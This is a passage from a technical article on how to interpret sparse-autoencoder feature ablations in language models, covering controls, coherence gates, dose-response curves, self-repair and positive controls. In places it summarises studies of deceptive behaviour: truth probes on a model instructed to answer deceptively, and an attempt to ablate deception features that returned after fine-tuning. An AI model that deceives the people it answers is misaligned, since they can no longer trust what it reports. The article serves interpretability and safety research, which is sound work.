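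The size of the gap is still evidence, because a target four standard deviations below the controls is much more convincing than one that barely ranks last. But turning that distance into a small p-value requires an assumption about how random sets vary, and we can hardly check that assumption with only three sets.

#### When random controls fail

A random control set can miss the few features that keep a model fluent. If 100 features in the dictionary are essential, a random twelve include none of them about 93% of the time. Ablating the control set then looks harmless, and a target set that happens to contain one of the 100 looks special, even though that feature matters for all text.

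A large ablation may have no matched control. If 100 features are active on each token of a medical answer, and 90 of them are among the 4,000 target features related to medicine and caution, only ten are left for a control. No control set drawn from the rest of the dictionary can match the amount removed, so the researcher has to test a smaller target set.

In the isolation test, the equivalent control keeps twelve matched random features and removes everything else. If the model also loops with those features, the comparison shows only that neither set is enough to keep the model fluent.

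### Selectivity tests

An ablation may do clearly more harm than the random controls and still be harming everything the model does. For example, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* identified the attention heads and MLP blocks that mattered most for each of six tasks, including addition and science questions. On most tasks, removing the task's own components did more harm than removing a random set of the same size and mix of types, so by that test the components were necessary for the task.

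The study then removed each task's components while testing the model on the other tasks, and calculated a specificity gap:

gap = drop on task A from A's own circuit − average drop on task A from the other tasks' circuits

With one method of finding circuits, another task's circuit did almost as much harm as the task's own, with an average gap of 0.7 percentage points. With a second method, the gap was 5.4 points. Circuits made of single neurons had much larger gaps, at 29.4 and 26.8 points. In Gemma-2-2B, circuits made of SAE features had a gap of 28.3% of baseline accuracy, while those made of whole components had none. SAE features can therefore be fairly specific, though the study calls this evidence preliminary.

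The researcher can apply this design by using the same selection method on a second behaviour, such as ending legal answers with advice to see a lawyer. If removing the legal features eliminates the medical advice just as effectively, that casts serious doubt on the account of the medical features. It wouldn't necessarily mean general damage, though, because the two behaviours may share a feature for recommending a professional. The second behaviour therefore shouldn't be too similar to the first.

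#### Loss on ordinary text

A broader check is how well the ablated model predicts text it did not generate. The usual measure is cross-entropy loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. Comparing the rise in loss on two kinds of text shows whether the damage is selective. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, made this comparison on translations of the same sentences into ten languages. They found features that were much more active in one language than in the others, and removed the directions of the top two for each language. The loss rose much more for the target language than for the others. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports a similar pattern in perplexity.

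For the medical features, the comparison could use news articles, computer code, and medical answers with the advice removed. If the loss rises on all three, the ablation has caused general damage. If it rises only on the medical answers, the features carry medical content beyond the advice.

A model's output can be unreadable even when its average loss rises only slightly. Suppose the loss rises by 5 on the 1% of tokens that end sentences, and not at all elsewhere. The average rises by only 0.05, which increases perplexity by about 5%, but each sentence ending becomes about 150 times less probable. The model might then write sentences that never end. Measuring loss this way also gives the model correct text before every prediction, so it can't show the feedback that turns a small error into a loop.

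#### Forced-choice scoring

Forced-choice scoring, such as the earlier comparison of "See a doctor" with "Drink plenty of water", needs no free generation. It can also test unrelated knowledge, as the science questions did in the narrative study.

Forced-choice tests and free generation can give different results. In *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow*, removing one French-specific feature from Gemma 3 suppressed the model's production of French but didn't affect its comprehension of French or its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning. A researcher who looked only at the generated text might have concluded that the model had lost its French, and would have missed the effect by looking only at comprehension and MMLU.

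A good forced-choice score after a collapse therefore shows only that the model can still use the tested knowledge to rank answers.

#### Three criteria that must hold together

Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, combined forced choice, random controls and a check for general damage in one test. They asked whether models have features that detect grammatical errors and make ungrammatical sentences less probable. Their data were pairs of sentences that differ in one word, one grammatical and one not, covering 13 kinds of grammatical rule. They selected features that were more active on the ungrammatical sentences and removed them from six models, at several layers. For a rule to pass, three things had to be true at the same layer:

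1. The ungrammatical sentences become more probable, by more than with random sets of equal size.
2. The grammatical sentences hardly change, with an average shift in log-probability below 0.05 and no significant difference from the random sets.
3. The effect is greater on ungrammatical sentences than on grammatical ones, and this difference exceeds the one with random sets.

The first criterion held for many rules in every model, but all three together held with statistical significance for only one rule, in GPT-2 small. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2, removing the features raised the log-probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.26, while random ablation lowered it slightly. Removing the features also raised the log-probability of *grammatical* sentences by 0.23, so nearly the whole effect applied to both kinds of sentence. The first criterion misses this because the rise for ungrammatical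 sentences, taken alone, looks like the removal of an error detector.

The criteria are stricter than they need to be because, with many sentence pairs, even a tiny difference from the random sets can be statistically significant. For irregular word forms, the targeted ablation shifted grammatical sentences by only 0.016 and the random one by 0.029, but the rule still failed the second criterion because the difference was significant. An equivalence test would avoid this by checking whether the difference is smaller than a margin fixed in advance.

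Hardy and Padó's formula for the third criterion also uses the two sentences' log-probabilities after ablation, not the change from ablation, so it includes any preference the model already had. For subject-verb agreement, ablation raised the log-probability of the ungrammatical sentences by 0.03 more than that of the grammatical ones, but the criterion failed because the grammatical sentences were still more probable. Hardy and Padó's negative conclusion doesn't depend on this criterion alone, since the second criterion also failed in most cases.

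In the medical case, the first criterion is that removing the twelve features should lower the probability of "See a doctor" more than removing matched random features does. The second is that other sentences that suit the answer should keep roughly their old probabilities, and the third is that the probability of the advice should fall by more than theirs. A damaged model would usually fail the second criterion, even if the advice became much less likely.

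### The coherence gate

Under a coherence gate, researchers interpret a change in behaviour only if the output is still well formed. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis et al., 2026) used one in a study of truth probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations to tell true statements from false ones. A probe can work well by relying on information that the model itself never uses, so the researchers tested whether the features behind the probe affect the model's answers.

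They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements, instructed it to answer deceptively, and compared its scores for "True" and "False" as the next token. They then ranked the 16,384 features of an SAE at layer 20 by how closely each feature's direction aligned with the probe's. Separately, they ranked the features by the gradient of the difference between the "True" and "False" scores, which estimates how strongly a small change in each feature would affect the answer.

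The two rankings had only twelve of their top 100 features in common, though fewer than one would be expected by chance. The researchers called features near the top of both rankings *shared* and those near the top of only the probe's ranking *probe-only*. They subtracted each set's contribution from the residual stream, leaving the error term in place, and counted how often the answer flipped between "True" and "False".

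Removing shared features flipped up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for probe-only features and 1% for random ones. The 27% comes from a set of 54 features. The results below are averages over five random seeds, with 16 features in every set.

| Set of 16 features | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| Chosen by a method that accounts for activation strength | 17.6% |
| Shared by both rankings | 12.1% |
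| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% |
| Random | 0.8% |

When Tiwari and colleagues chose features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap between shared and probe-only features narrowed from 27% against 6% to 12.2% against 8.5%. The order stayed the same, but the earlier figures overstate how well the two kinds of feature can be told apart.

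#### What the gate and the other checks rule out

The gate measured the share of outputs that were a valid "True" or "False" token. That share stayed at 100% for every set. Three other results are also evidence against general damage.

Ablating the shared set removed 5.7% of the length of the residual-stream vector on average. Ablating the features most aligned with the probe removed 13.9% but flipped fewer answers, so the amount removed cannot explain why the shared set flipped more. This comparison is valuable because Tiwari and colleagues matched their random sets only by number of features, and ablating those sets barely changed the model.

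The next-token distribution also changed little overall. The researchers measured this with the KL divergence, which is zero for two identical distributions p and q and grows as they differ:

KL = Σ p ln(p/q), summed over all tokens

The average for the shared set was 0.11 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). If a model could answer only "True" or "False", lowering the probability of "True" from 0.75 to 0.52 would give about 0.11 nats. A change of that size is enough to bring an answer close to flipping without affecting much else.

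Of 800 answers, 86 flipped from "True" to "False" and only four flipped the other way. Tiwari and colleagues take this consistency as a sign that the features play a causal role. Consistency alone is weak evidence against damage, though, because a damaged model may also favour one answer. A model that always answered "False" would pass the gate perfectly, but this model still answered "True" to 628 of the 800 statements, down from 710.

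#### Gates for longer text

A one-token answer cannot contain a loop. If the model had written "True" 200 more times after its first token, the gate would still have measured full coherence. A divergence of 0.11 at one token also doesn't guarantee that a long answer is safe. Divergences add up over a text, so 0.11 nats per token would come to 22 nats over 200 tokens. Two models that far apart will usually write different answers, though the second model's answer may be just as readable.

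For the medical answers, the gate has to use the whole text. The researcher could decide in advance to interpret the advice rate only if at most 10% of the answers are degenerate and that share is no more than five percentage points above the average for the matched random sets. These thresholds are arbitrary, so she should also report the counts. The gate should accept or reject a whole condition, because using it to discard individual answers would select the questions that were easiest for the ablated model.

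Passing the gate rules out one explanation for a missing behaviour, but selectivity tests are still necessary because the model may have lost medical knowledge or the ability to follow instructions.

### Dose-response curves

After a single large ablation, the model may be too damaged for the result to be informative. A dose-response curve also shows the effects of smaller ablations. The researcher ranks the features by how strongly they are linked to the behaviour, removes more and more of them, and records the behaviour and the fluency of the output at each step. The invented curve below is for the 4,000 features related to medicine and caution, with fifty questions at each step.

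| Features removed | Fluent with advice | Fluent without advice | Degenerate or unscorable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46 | 3 | 1 |
| 250 | 31 | 18 | 1 |
| 500 | 12 | 36 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 36 | 8 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 13 | 36 |
| 4,000 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

The result at 4,000 ablated features is not evidence for or against the hypothesis, but the result at 500 is very informative because the advice has fallen from 46 answers to 12 while nearly all the text is still fluent. If the advice had stayed in almost every fluent answer until the loops began, the curve would have provided no evidence that these features produce it.

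Each step needs its own matched random sets, because removing 500 random features doesn't show how much damage removing 2,000 would do. Plotting the results against the norm removed also helps, since the first 250 features may account for more of it than the next 1,000. Testing several steps makes it more likely that one will look favourable by chance, so the researcher should choose the step on half of the questions and report the result on the other half.

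*When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026) found this kind of collapse in Gemma-2-9B. The output stayed coherent with 800 or 1,600 selected features removed, but lost most of its coherence at 3,200. Measuring only unsafe content would have been misleading at 3,200.

Removing more features does not always change behaviour more. As Tiwari and colleagues removed more shared features, the proportion of answers that flipped rose to 31% at 96 features, then fell to 10% at 126. The output remained coherent. The proportion fell because the lowest-ranked features pushed the answer in the opposite direction, so removing them cancelled part of the earlier effect. Testing only the full set would have shown about a third of the effect of removing 96 features.

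When McKenzie and colleagues varied the strength of their steering, the rate at which the model restarted its answers also rose and then fell, but for a different reason. It peaked at 2.7% of responses, at a strength slightly below their usual setting. Weak steering gave the model little to correct, and strong steering made the output repetitive despite the repetition penalty. This curve has a similar shape to the previous one, but only this one comes from broken text, so a record of fluency helps distinguish them.

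### Finding the cause by halving the set

If the text collapses even though smaller ablations left it readable, the researcher can try to find the features responsible by splitting the removed set into two random halves, ablating each separately, and continuing with whichever half still makes the model loop. If a single feature causes the loops, finding it among 4,000 takes about twelve rounds, because halving 4,000 twelve times leaves roughly one. Finding it among the 16,372 features of the isolation test would take about fourteen.

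Fluency should be the only criterion in the search. A researcher who also watches the advice, and stops when it has disappeared from readable text, has searched through many subsets for the result she wanted. Using questions unrelated to medicine removes this temptation.

Once she has found the features whose removal breaks the text, she can restore them and repeat the original removal test, but this changes the hypothesis being tested. If she restores 20 of the 4,000 features, the result applies only to the other 3,980, and the 20 may have been responsible for both fluency and advice.

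Halving works poorly if the features interact. Both halves may leave the model fluent because the damage builds up gradually, or because each half contains a backup for something in the other. Both may also cause loops, in which case there are at least two causes to follow. Some published results suggest that interactions are common:

- Deng and colleagues found that removing two French features together raised the loss on French text by more than the sum of their separate effects in some layers. On Spanish and Japanese text, the effects simply added up.
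- McKenzie and colleagues divided their 26 features into those more active on off-topic text and those more active on relevant text. On new prompts, removing either group alone reduced successful restarts by about as much as removing all 26, so the effects of the groups overlapped.
- *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) used a measure that is practically zero when effects simply add up. On one task in Gemma-3 1B, it rose from 0.046 to 0.087 as the selected set grew.

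If the text doesn't loop when either half of the features is removed alone, the researcher can keep one half removed and also remove parts of the other until it does. This finds a combination of features whose removal is enough to cause the collapse, though a different random split might find another.

### Restoring general-purpose features

The other repair doesn't require finding the exact cause. The researcher keeps features that the model needs for almost any text, and then repeats the test of the twelve. Restoring dense features is a simple version of this. A more direct method is to choose the features by how much harm their removal does to ordinary text:

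1. Collect text that has nothing to do with medicine or advice.
2. Set each feature to zero in turn and measure the rise in loss on this text. With a large dictionary, a gradient estimate can narrow down the candidates first.
3. Rank the features by this damage and leave out the twelve under study.
4. In the isolation test, keep the highest-ranked features, and add more until answers to non-medical questions are about as fluent as the intact model's.
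5. Fix this background set, and run the medical questions with the background alone, with the background and the twelve, and with the background and twelve matched random features.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ranks features by how much removing them damages predictions of Wikipedia text, though it uses the ranking to choose features for changing verb forms. It also selects its edits on one set of sentences and tests them on another with different templates and words. Using separate text for selection and testing makes sense here too, because a background set chosen on the medical questions could include features that produce the advice.

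If the advice appears with the twelve features but not with either of the other two sets, the twelve are sufficient in a model that has general language ability, which is close to the claim the researcher wanted to test. If the advice appears with the background alone, the model has another way to produce it, so the test can't show what the twelve contribute. If all three runs produce fluent answers without the advice, the result counts against the account, although the twelve may need some medical features that the background lacks.

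Ranking features one at a time can also miss some that the model needs. If two features do the same job, removing either one does little harm, so both rank low and the background may include neither. The later steps would then show that the model still can't write well. Adding many more features may fix this, but it weakens the claim, since a model with a background of several thousand features is no longer very different from the intact model.

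No published study seems to have tried halving or restoration on a model that had collapsed into loops. The closest is *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, which ablated shared and task-only components separately. Ablating the components that two tasks shared caused the largest drop in accuracy on every task except addition. Ablating the addition-only components removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks, but for each of the other five tasks, ablating the task-only components harmed other tasks at least as much as the task itself. Splitting a set can therefore sometimes separate general components from task-specific ones. But the study ablated whole heads and MLP blocks, measured only single answers, and did not restore anything after a collapse, so how well halving and restoration work for long text is still unknown.

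## When the text stays fluent and the behaviour survives

Suppose the researcher removes only the twelve features, and all fifty answers are fluent. The output passes the coherence gate, matched random sets do no harm, and 45 answers still end with advice to see a doctor, compared with 46 before. General damage cannot explain this result, so it can count against the feature-level account. How much it counts depends on which of these claims the account makes:

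- These features are necessary, so the model does not give the advice without them.
- These features contribute, so the advice is more likely with them than without them.
- This SAE has the right units, so its features correspond to what the model uses to produce the advice.

If the ablation removed what the twelve features supply, the survival of 45 out of 50 answers contradicts the claim that those features are necessary. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that they contribute, because a contribution may be too small to change the answer. It bears only indirectly on whether SAE features are the right units of analysis, since the SAE might represent the advice well with features outside the twelve.

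### Did the ablation remove anything?

Ablating a feature that never fires changes nothing. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) measures how often this happens in a toy model whose true features are known. The model squeezes 32 features into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of them well. Bal trained SAEs on its activations, matched each true feature to the SAE feature with the most similar direction, and ablated the match when only the true feature was present. In a deliberately degraded SAE, 17 of the 22 matches never fired, compared with 2 of the 22 in a well-trained SAE.

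The figure of 17 overstates the problem, because most of the degraded SAE's matches were poor. Only about a tenth of the true features had a match with a cosine of at least 0.90, the usual standard. Bal later retrained both SAEs and counted only matches that met this standard. Of these, 3 of 18 never fired in the degraded SAE and 2 of 22 never fired in the good one. In a published SAE for GPT-2 small, one of seven never fired.

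The two silent matches in the good SAE had cosines of 0.9997 and 0.9998, ignoring sign. In both cases, the toy model stored two features in opposite directions along the same line. The SAE learned one feature for the line, and because activations can't be negative, that feature fires for only one of the two. A researcher who chose her twelve features by direction, for instance by how closely they align with a probe, should therefore check that they fire on the answers she tests.

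The ablation also has to reach the right layer. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the default assistant of Gemma-3-4B-IT with characters the model plays or writes about. At layer 9, they found four features that, when amplified, made the assistant step in and comment on the role or story, but they found none at layers 17 and 22. At layer 29, with five layers left, preliminary steering had little effect on the text. An ablation can therefore come too late, when other features already carry the effects of an earlier step.

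An ablation limited to the generated tokens also misses the relevant features if the model selects its advice while processing the question.

### Redundant features and self-repair

An SAE may split one concept across several features, so when one is removed, the others can still produce the behaviour. Danilov and colleagues give this as one reason for preferring steering to ablation. Their other reason is that the model has the same information at several tokens, so it can recover from one position what an ablation removed at another. In a preliminary check, ablating a single feature rarely changed the behaviour they knew was tied to it.

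They give no numbers for that check. Ablation can make a feature look irrelevant because a duplicate remains, whereas steering can make a feature look causal because the push is large. When they steered with 50 random directions per layer, at strengths typical of real features, between 40% and 72% of the directions had a consistent effect on the text.

To look for duplicates, the researcher can remove the twelve features together with others that fire on the same tokens or point in similar directions. If the text stays fluent but the advice disappears, and removing matched control features doesn't have the same effect, the twelve may belong to a redundant group. That group might be necessary for the advice even though the twelve alone are not.

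Later layers can also compensate for a missing component, which researchers call self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues ablated one attention layer at a time in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) and found that another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might have explained the effect. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair after ablating single attention heads, on ordinary text and in several model families (*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, 2024).

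They started from a head's direct effect, which is how much its output raises the score (logit) of the correct next token without passing through any later component. If nothing later depended on the head, ablating it would change the logit by the change in its direct effect. They therefore define

self-repair = Δlogit − Δ(direct effect)

Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on a logit, and replacing its output with its output on an unrelated text lowers that logit by only 0.2. The replacement output has a direct effect near zero, so self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

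Some of this repair is a side effect of normalisation, which scales up the other contributions to the correct token once the head's output is gone. Rushing and Nanda estimate, as a rough indication, that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect. Some also comes from neurons that normally cancel part of the head's output. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head removes the subtraction too, and the logit falls by only 0.3. A second head can also take over, as "backup" heads do in GPT-2 small when the heads that normally copy a name are missing.

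Self-repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens, sometimes exceeding the original effect. It could explain why a behaviour survives ablation, but that explanation needs to be tested. These experiments ablated heads and layers, so their results may not apply to SAE features.

The researcher can test for self-repair on an answer cut off just before the advice. She looks for later components that raise the probability of the advice more after the ablation than before it, then repeats the ablation while holding those components at their original values. If the probability of the advice now falls, those components were compensating for the ablation. The twelve features would then contribute to the advice in the intact model without being necessary for it.

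Information can also survive in the SAE's error term, and dropping that term is a way to check. In *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) conclude that controlling the named SAE features does not guarantee control of the behaviour.

### An experiment on introspection

Several of these problems occurred together in an informal experiment with Gemma 3 4B. The experimenter added a vector representing a concept to the residual stream at layer 20 and recorded whether the model reported noticing it. Eleven of the 262,144 features in an SAE at layer 22 were much more active when the model reported the added vector than when it missed it. Their labels, such as self-monitoring and hedging, seemed to fit the task.

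The experimenter then zeroed all eleven features, keeping the error term. The model detected 75% of injections, compared with 70% without the ablation (p = 0.66). In a second test, the experimenter activated the features without injecting anything. The model falsely reported an injection in 35% of trials, compared with 49% in ordinary control trials (p = 0.024). The experimenter concluded that the features accompany introspection but do not cause it.

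The ablation arm had 80 trials. If the baseline also had 80, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.75 × 0.25/80 + 0.70 × 0.30/80) ≈ 0.070

The 95% interval is 5 ± 1.96 × 7.0 percentage points, or about −9 to +19, so the data are compatible with the ablation lowering detection by nine points. The experiment would need about 350 trials in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 70% to 60%.

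The baseline may have had fewer than 80 trials. The reported p-value of 0.66 comes from Fisher's exact test, which would give 0.60 with 80 trials in each arm. A baseline of 40 trials would give 0.66 and widen the interval to about −12 to +22 points.

If the features were essential for telling real injections from imagined ones, removing them should lower detection only to about 49%, because the rate of false reports is high. That 21-point fall would lie outside both intervals.

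A more serious limitation is that the ablation changed only the last token position at each step. Any activity of the eleven features at earlier prompt positions remained, and the layers above could still use it through attention. The model might therefore depend on these features even if the ablation does not show it.

The result supports only part of the experimenter's conclusion. It is good evidence that the model doesn't need these features *at the last position of layer 22* to report an injection. It does not show that they contribute nothing, or that the model could do without them at every position. In the second test, false reports fell by 14 points when the features were activated, which suggests that activating them has some effect. Activating random features equally strongly would show whether that effect is specific to these eleven features.

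The experimenter also acknowledges that four concepts may be too few, that the SAE may be too narrow, and that introspection may be spread over many layers and features. In each case, the claim that the eleven features at this position are necessary would still fail, but another feature-level account could be correct.

### Contribution without necessity

Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, reports a clearer case of features that contribute without being necessary. GPT-2 small had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct name is the one that appears only once. Munigety trained a small SAE on layer 9 at the last position. For each of 16 names, the SAE had at least one feature that was far more active when that name was the answer than when it was the repeated name.

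Ablating one of these features lowered the logit difference between the right and wrong names by an average of 0.67 in sentences where the feature's own name was the answer, and had almost no effect on other sentences. Munigety then ablated several at once and measured the effect across all sentences.

| Features ablated | Mean logit difference | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.71 | 100% |
| 1 | 3.60 | 98.4% |
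| 5 | 3.47 | 98.4% |
| 10 | 3.32 | 98.4% |
| 15 | 3.33 | 98.4% |

The model still chose the right name in 98.4% of sentences with fifteen features ablated, so those features were not necessary for choosing it. But this is a limited test of redundancy, because the ten most selective features belonged to ten different names, and each sentence probably lost only one feature that mattered to it. If all 16 names were equally common, ablating those ten should lower the average by about 10/16 × 0.67 ≈ 0.42, close to the observed 0.39. A stronger test would ablate several features for the same name.

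Accuracy also hides much of the effect. A logit difference of 3.71 makes the right name about 41 times as likely as the wrong one. Subtracting 0.67 reduces that to about 21 times, which halves the odds but rarely changes the choice. Ablating the medical features could likewise halve the odds of "See a doctor" without changing any greedy answer. The researcher should therefore measure the probability of the advice as well as its frequency.

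Choosing features for high selectivity may make a contribution harder to find. Among Munigety's ten features, the two most selective had the smallest effects, at 0.34 and 0.30. The correlation between selectivity and effect was −0.56, but with only ten features this could be chance.

Rewording the sentences also weakened the effect. The average fall in logit difference shrank from 0.89 to 0.42, although the features remained nearly as active as before. An ablation can therefore understate the features' contribution if the test questions differ from those used to find the features.

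### When a behaviour returns after retraining

Some experiments train the model between ablations, so they test whether training restores the behaviour. *Cyclic Ablation* (Kapelko, 2025) tried to remove deception from DistilGPT-2, an 82-million-parameter model. Each cycle ablated up to 50 SAE features linked to deceptive statements, then fine-tuned the model for several epochs on deceptive statements alone. A deception score fell after every ablation and rose again during fine-tuning, often above its earlier level. Over ten cycles, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from about 41.5 to 56.5.

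Kapelko takes this as evidence that deception is spread across the model and entangled with its general language ability. But the model had just been trained on examples of the behaviour, so the experiment shows that it could relearn the behaviour after losing certain features. Those features may still have been necessary before they were removed.

It is unclear how much *behaviour* returned, because the score is based on feature activations rather than the model's answers. The score divides a feature's maximum activation on deceptive statements by its mean activation on truthful ones. A feature with a mean of 1 and a maximum of 8 on both kinds of statement would score 8, even though it doesn't distinguish between them.

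The rise in perplexity has a similar problem. Most of it occurred during fine-tuning, and training on a thousand deceptive statements could worsen predictions of Wikipedia text even without an ablation. Separating the causes would require one run with fine-tuning alone and another with random features ablated. Kapelko suggests the random-feature run as future work.

### Positive controls

An ablation that leaves the behaviour intact is informative only if the experiment could have detected an effect. A positive control tests this by running the same pipeline on an effect that other evidence has established.

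Munigety chose the name task partly because earlier work had identified the attention heads responsible for it. Before ablating SAE features, he copied head outputs from one run of the model into another and recovered the same heads. Copying the output of a single head in layer 9 restored the full difference between the two runs. This showed that the prompts, the scoring and the copying worked, but it did not test the SAE ablation, so it would not have revealed a wrong feature index, for example. The fall of 0.67 on the matching names, with almost none on the others, is better evidence that the ablation worked.

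The control for the medical-feature ablation should use the same SAE, layer, positions and code. If this SAE contains a French-specific feature whose removal is known to suppress French output, the researcher can check whether her pipeline reproduces that effect. She also needs a control with a smaller effect, because a pipeline that detects a change of language could still miss a fall from 46 pieces of advice to 40.

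A natural positive control for the introspection experiment would have been to subtract the injected vector itself at layer 22, again only at the last position. If detection stayed near 70% instead of falling towards 49%, even removing the injected signal there would not suppress detection, so the result for the eleven features would be weak evidence about what they do.

Small artificial cases with known answers can catch errors in the code. Bal's first steering program always pushed a feature in the positive direction. In one test case, the matched feature pointed the opposite way, and the program measured an effect of exactly zero, although steering the feature with the correct sign worked. Without the test, the bug would have looked like evidence that the feature did nothing.

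### Does the dictionary contain the concept?

If the positive control works and researchers find no redundant group of features, the model may use information that the SAE does not represent as a feature. A real model's true features are unknown, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used artificial activations in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They created these from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. They then trained four types of SAE with the correct dictionary size and average number of active features.

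All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the fourth 43%. Almost all the features they found were among the most common. If real SAEs have the same bias, they are more likely to miss a concept that appears only at the end of some medical answers than one that appears in most sentences. Real features may not resemble the randomly chosen directions in this test, though, so the percentages can't be applied directly to real SAEs.

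The usual quality measures may not reveal the problem. Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on real activations while forcing each feature's direction to stay close to its random starting point. These SAEs scored 0.73 on a test of targeted edits and 0.87 on interpretability, while normal SAEs scored 0.72 and 0.90. The constraint still let each direction turn by up to about 37 degrees, so these SAEs could learn something. But a good score on such tests is weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

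Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a possible case of a missing concept when they tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe, which learns a single direction from labelled examples, worked well on unfamiliar jailbreaks, while probes built from a few SAE features did worse. The SAE might have failed to learn the concept, or the model might not represent harmful intent as one concept, in which case the linear probe combined many weaker clues. Sam Marks objected that even a perfect SAE might not make probes built from its features generalise better, so their worse performance does not show that the SAE is incomplete.

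The researcher can use a probe to narrow down why the medical advice survives. She trains it to predict, just before the end of an answer, whether the advice will follow, then ablates the probe's direction. If this reduces the advice while the text stays fluent, and ablating the twelve features does not, the layer carries information that the model uses and the twelve features don't capture. Other features in the dictionary may still capture it, so she should check them before concluding that the SAE has the wrong units. If neither ablation has any effect, the layer or position may be wrong.

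### Testing what a feature represents without ablation

A feature-level account can also fail because the features represent something simpler than their labels suggest. A researcher can test this without altering the model by changing the input text and observing the features.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, used this approach on features that seemed to represent reasoning. In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they selected the 100 features whose activation differed most between step-by-step reasoning and ordinary web text, as measured by Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation).

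For each feature, researchers found the words and short phrases that activated it most strongly and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. If a feature represents reasoning, adding "wait" or "therefore" to a passage without reasoning should not activate it much. But between 45% and 90% of the features responded to the insertions.

The upper end of that range includes weak responses. Ma and colleagues counted any significant increase with a d of at least 0.2, and used the strongest result from several ways of inserting the words. In the 14 combinations they report in most detail, between 23% and 66% of features showed a large increase (d of at least 0.8), which is still a serious problem for the label "reasoning feature".

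For each of 248 features that had not responded, a language model guessed what the feature detected and wrote examples meant to prove the reasoning label wrong. Some examples contained no reasoning but were meant to activate the feature, while others paraphrased real reasoning in a way meant to keep the feature inactive. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature.

This result partly reflects a strict standard. The language model had up to ten rounds to find exceptions, and even a feature that usually tracks reasoning might have a few. Ma and colleagues point out that reasoning could be spread across many features, or that one feature could mix reasoning with familiar phrases. The result counts against the claim that single features selected this way represent reasoning, but not against every feature-level account of it.

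For the medical advice, the researcher could insert words such as "symptoms" and "doctor" into a text about plumbing, and reword the advice as "It would be worth having someone qualified take a look at that". If the twelve features respond to the plumbing text but not to the reworded advice, they track medical vocabulary. The original description of them would then be wrong, although they could still help cause the advice, as a feature that tracks the word "symptoms" might.

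The problem may lie partly in how SAEs divide up text. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) tests SAEs trained on longer chunks of text instead of single tokens. It looks for features that detect relations such as planning and backtracking, then checks that they still respond when the usual words are gone and stay inactive when only those words remain. It reports that chunk-level features can recognise these relations across different wordings. The test measures detection, so it doesn't show whether the model uses those features to reason. But it suggests that an account can fail with one dictionary and succeed with another that has better units.

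## From results to a verdict: a worked case

This case and its numbers are invented. A language model often explains things by comparing them to something from everyday life, such as a firewall to a doorman or inflation to a slow leak. A researcher finds that forty of the 16,384 features in a dictionary are much more active just before such comparisons than elsewhere. She hypothesizes that these features produce the habit. She therefore expects that removing the forty will make comparisons much rarer, and that the forty are enough to produce them.

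She begins with an isolation test of the second claim. She writes 400 different requests for an explanation, samples one answer to each, and audits the answers. As a control, she keeps forty matched random features instead and repeats this with 19 random sets.

| Arm | Fluent with comparison | Fluent without | Degenerate | Unscorable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 280 | 112 | 4 | 4 |
| Only the forty left | 0 | 2 | 396 | 2 |
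| Only forty random features left (average) | 0 | 3 | 395 | 2 |

The rate of comparisons has fallen from 70% to zero, but it has fallen just as far with the random sets.

### How far a collapse should move belief

Bayes' rule gives the probability of the account after a result:

P(true | result) = P(result | true) · P(true) / [P(result | true) · P(true) + P(result | false) · P(false)]

Suppose the researcher starts with a 0.50 probability that the account is true. Removing nearly every feature will probably break the model regardless of which features produce the habit. She puts the probability of a collapse at 0.95 if the account is false and 0.90 if it is true, because there is a small chance that the right forty features would keep the text coherent. After seeing a collapse, her new probability is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.475), or about 0.49.

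Now suppose she removes only the forty features, and the model keeps writing fluently and making comparisons. This can happen even if her account is true, for example because other features duplicate the forty, but it should be uncommon if she has looked for duplicates. If the probability of this result is 0.10 when the account is true and 0.80 when it is false, her belief in the account falls from 0.50 to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40), or about 0.11.

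Only the ratio of the two probabilities matters. It is 0.95 for the collapse and 0.125 for the fluent null, so it would take about 39 independent collapses to lower her belief as much as one fluent null. The 396 loops fall far short of that because they probably all have the same cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* illustrates the same principle with the 1919 eclipse observations, which confirmed a prediction by Einstein. The more surprising a correct prediction is, the more it should raise confidence in the theory. A collapse after removing 16,344 features is unsurprising, so it should change her confidence very little.

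### What each outcome allows

The isolation test removed about 93% of the activation vector's length. Removing only the forty features changes it by about 6%, so the researcher turns to that removal test, which bears on her other claim. The test can end in four main ways, depending on how the model behaves without the forty features (the target) and without matched random sets of features (the controls).

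| Outcome | What she may conclude | Next test |
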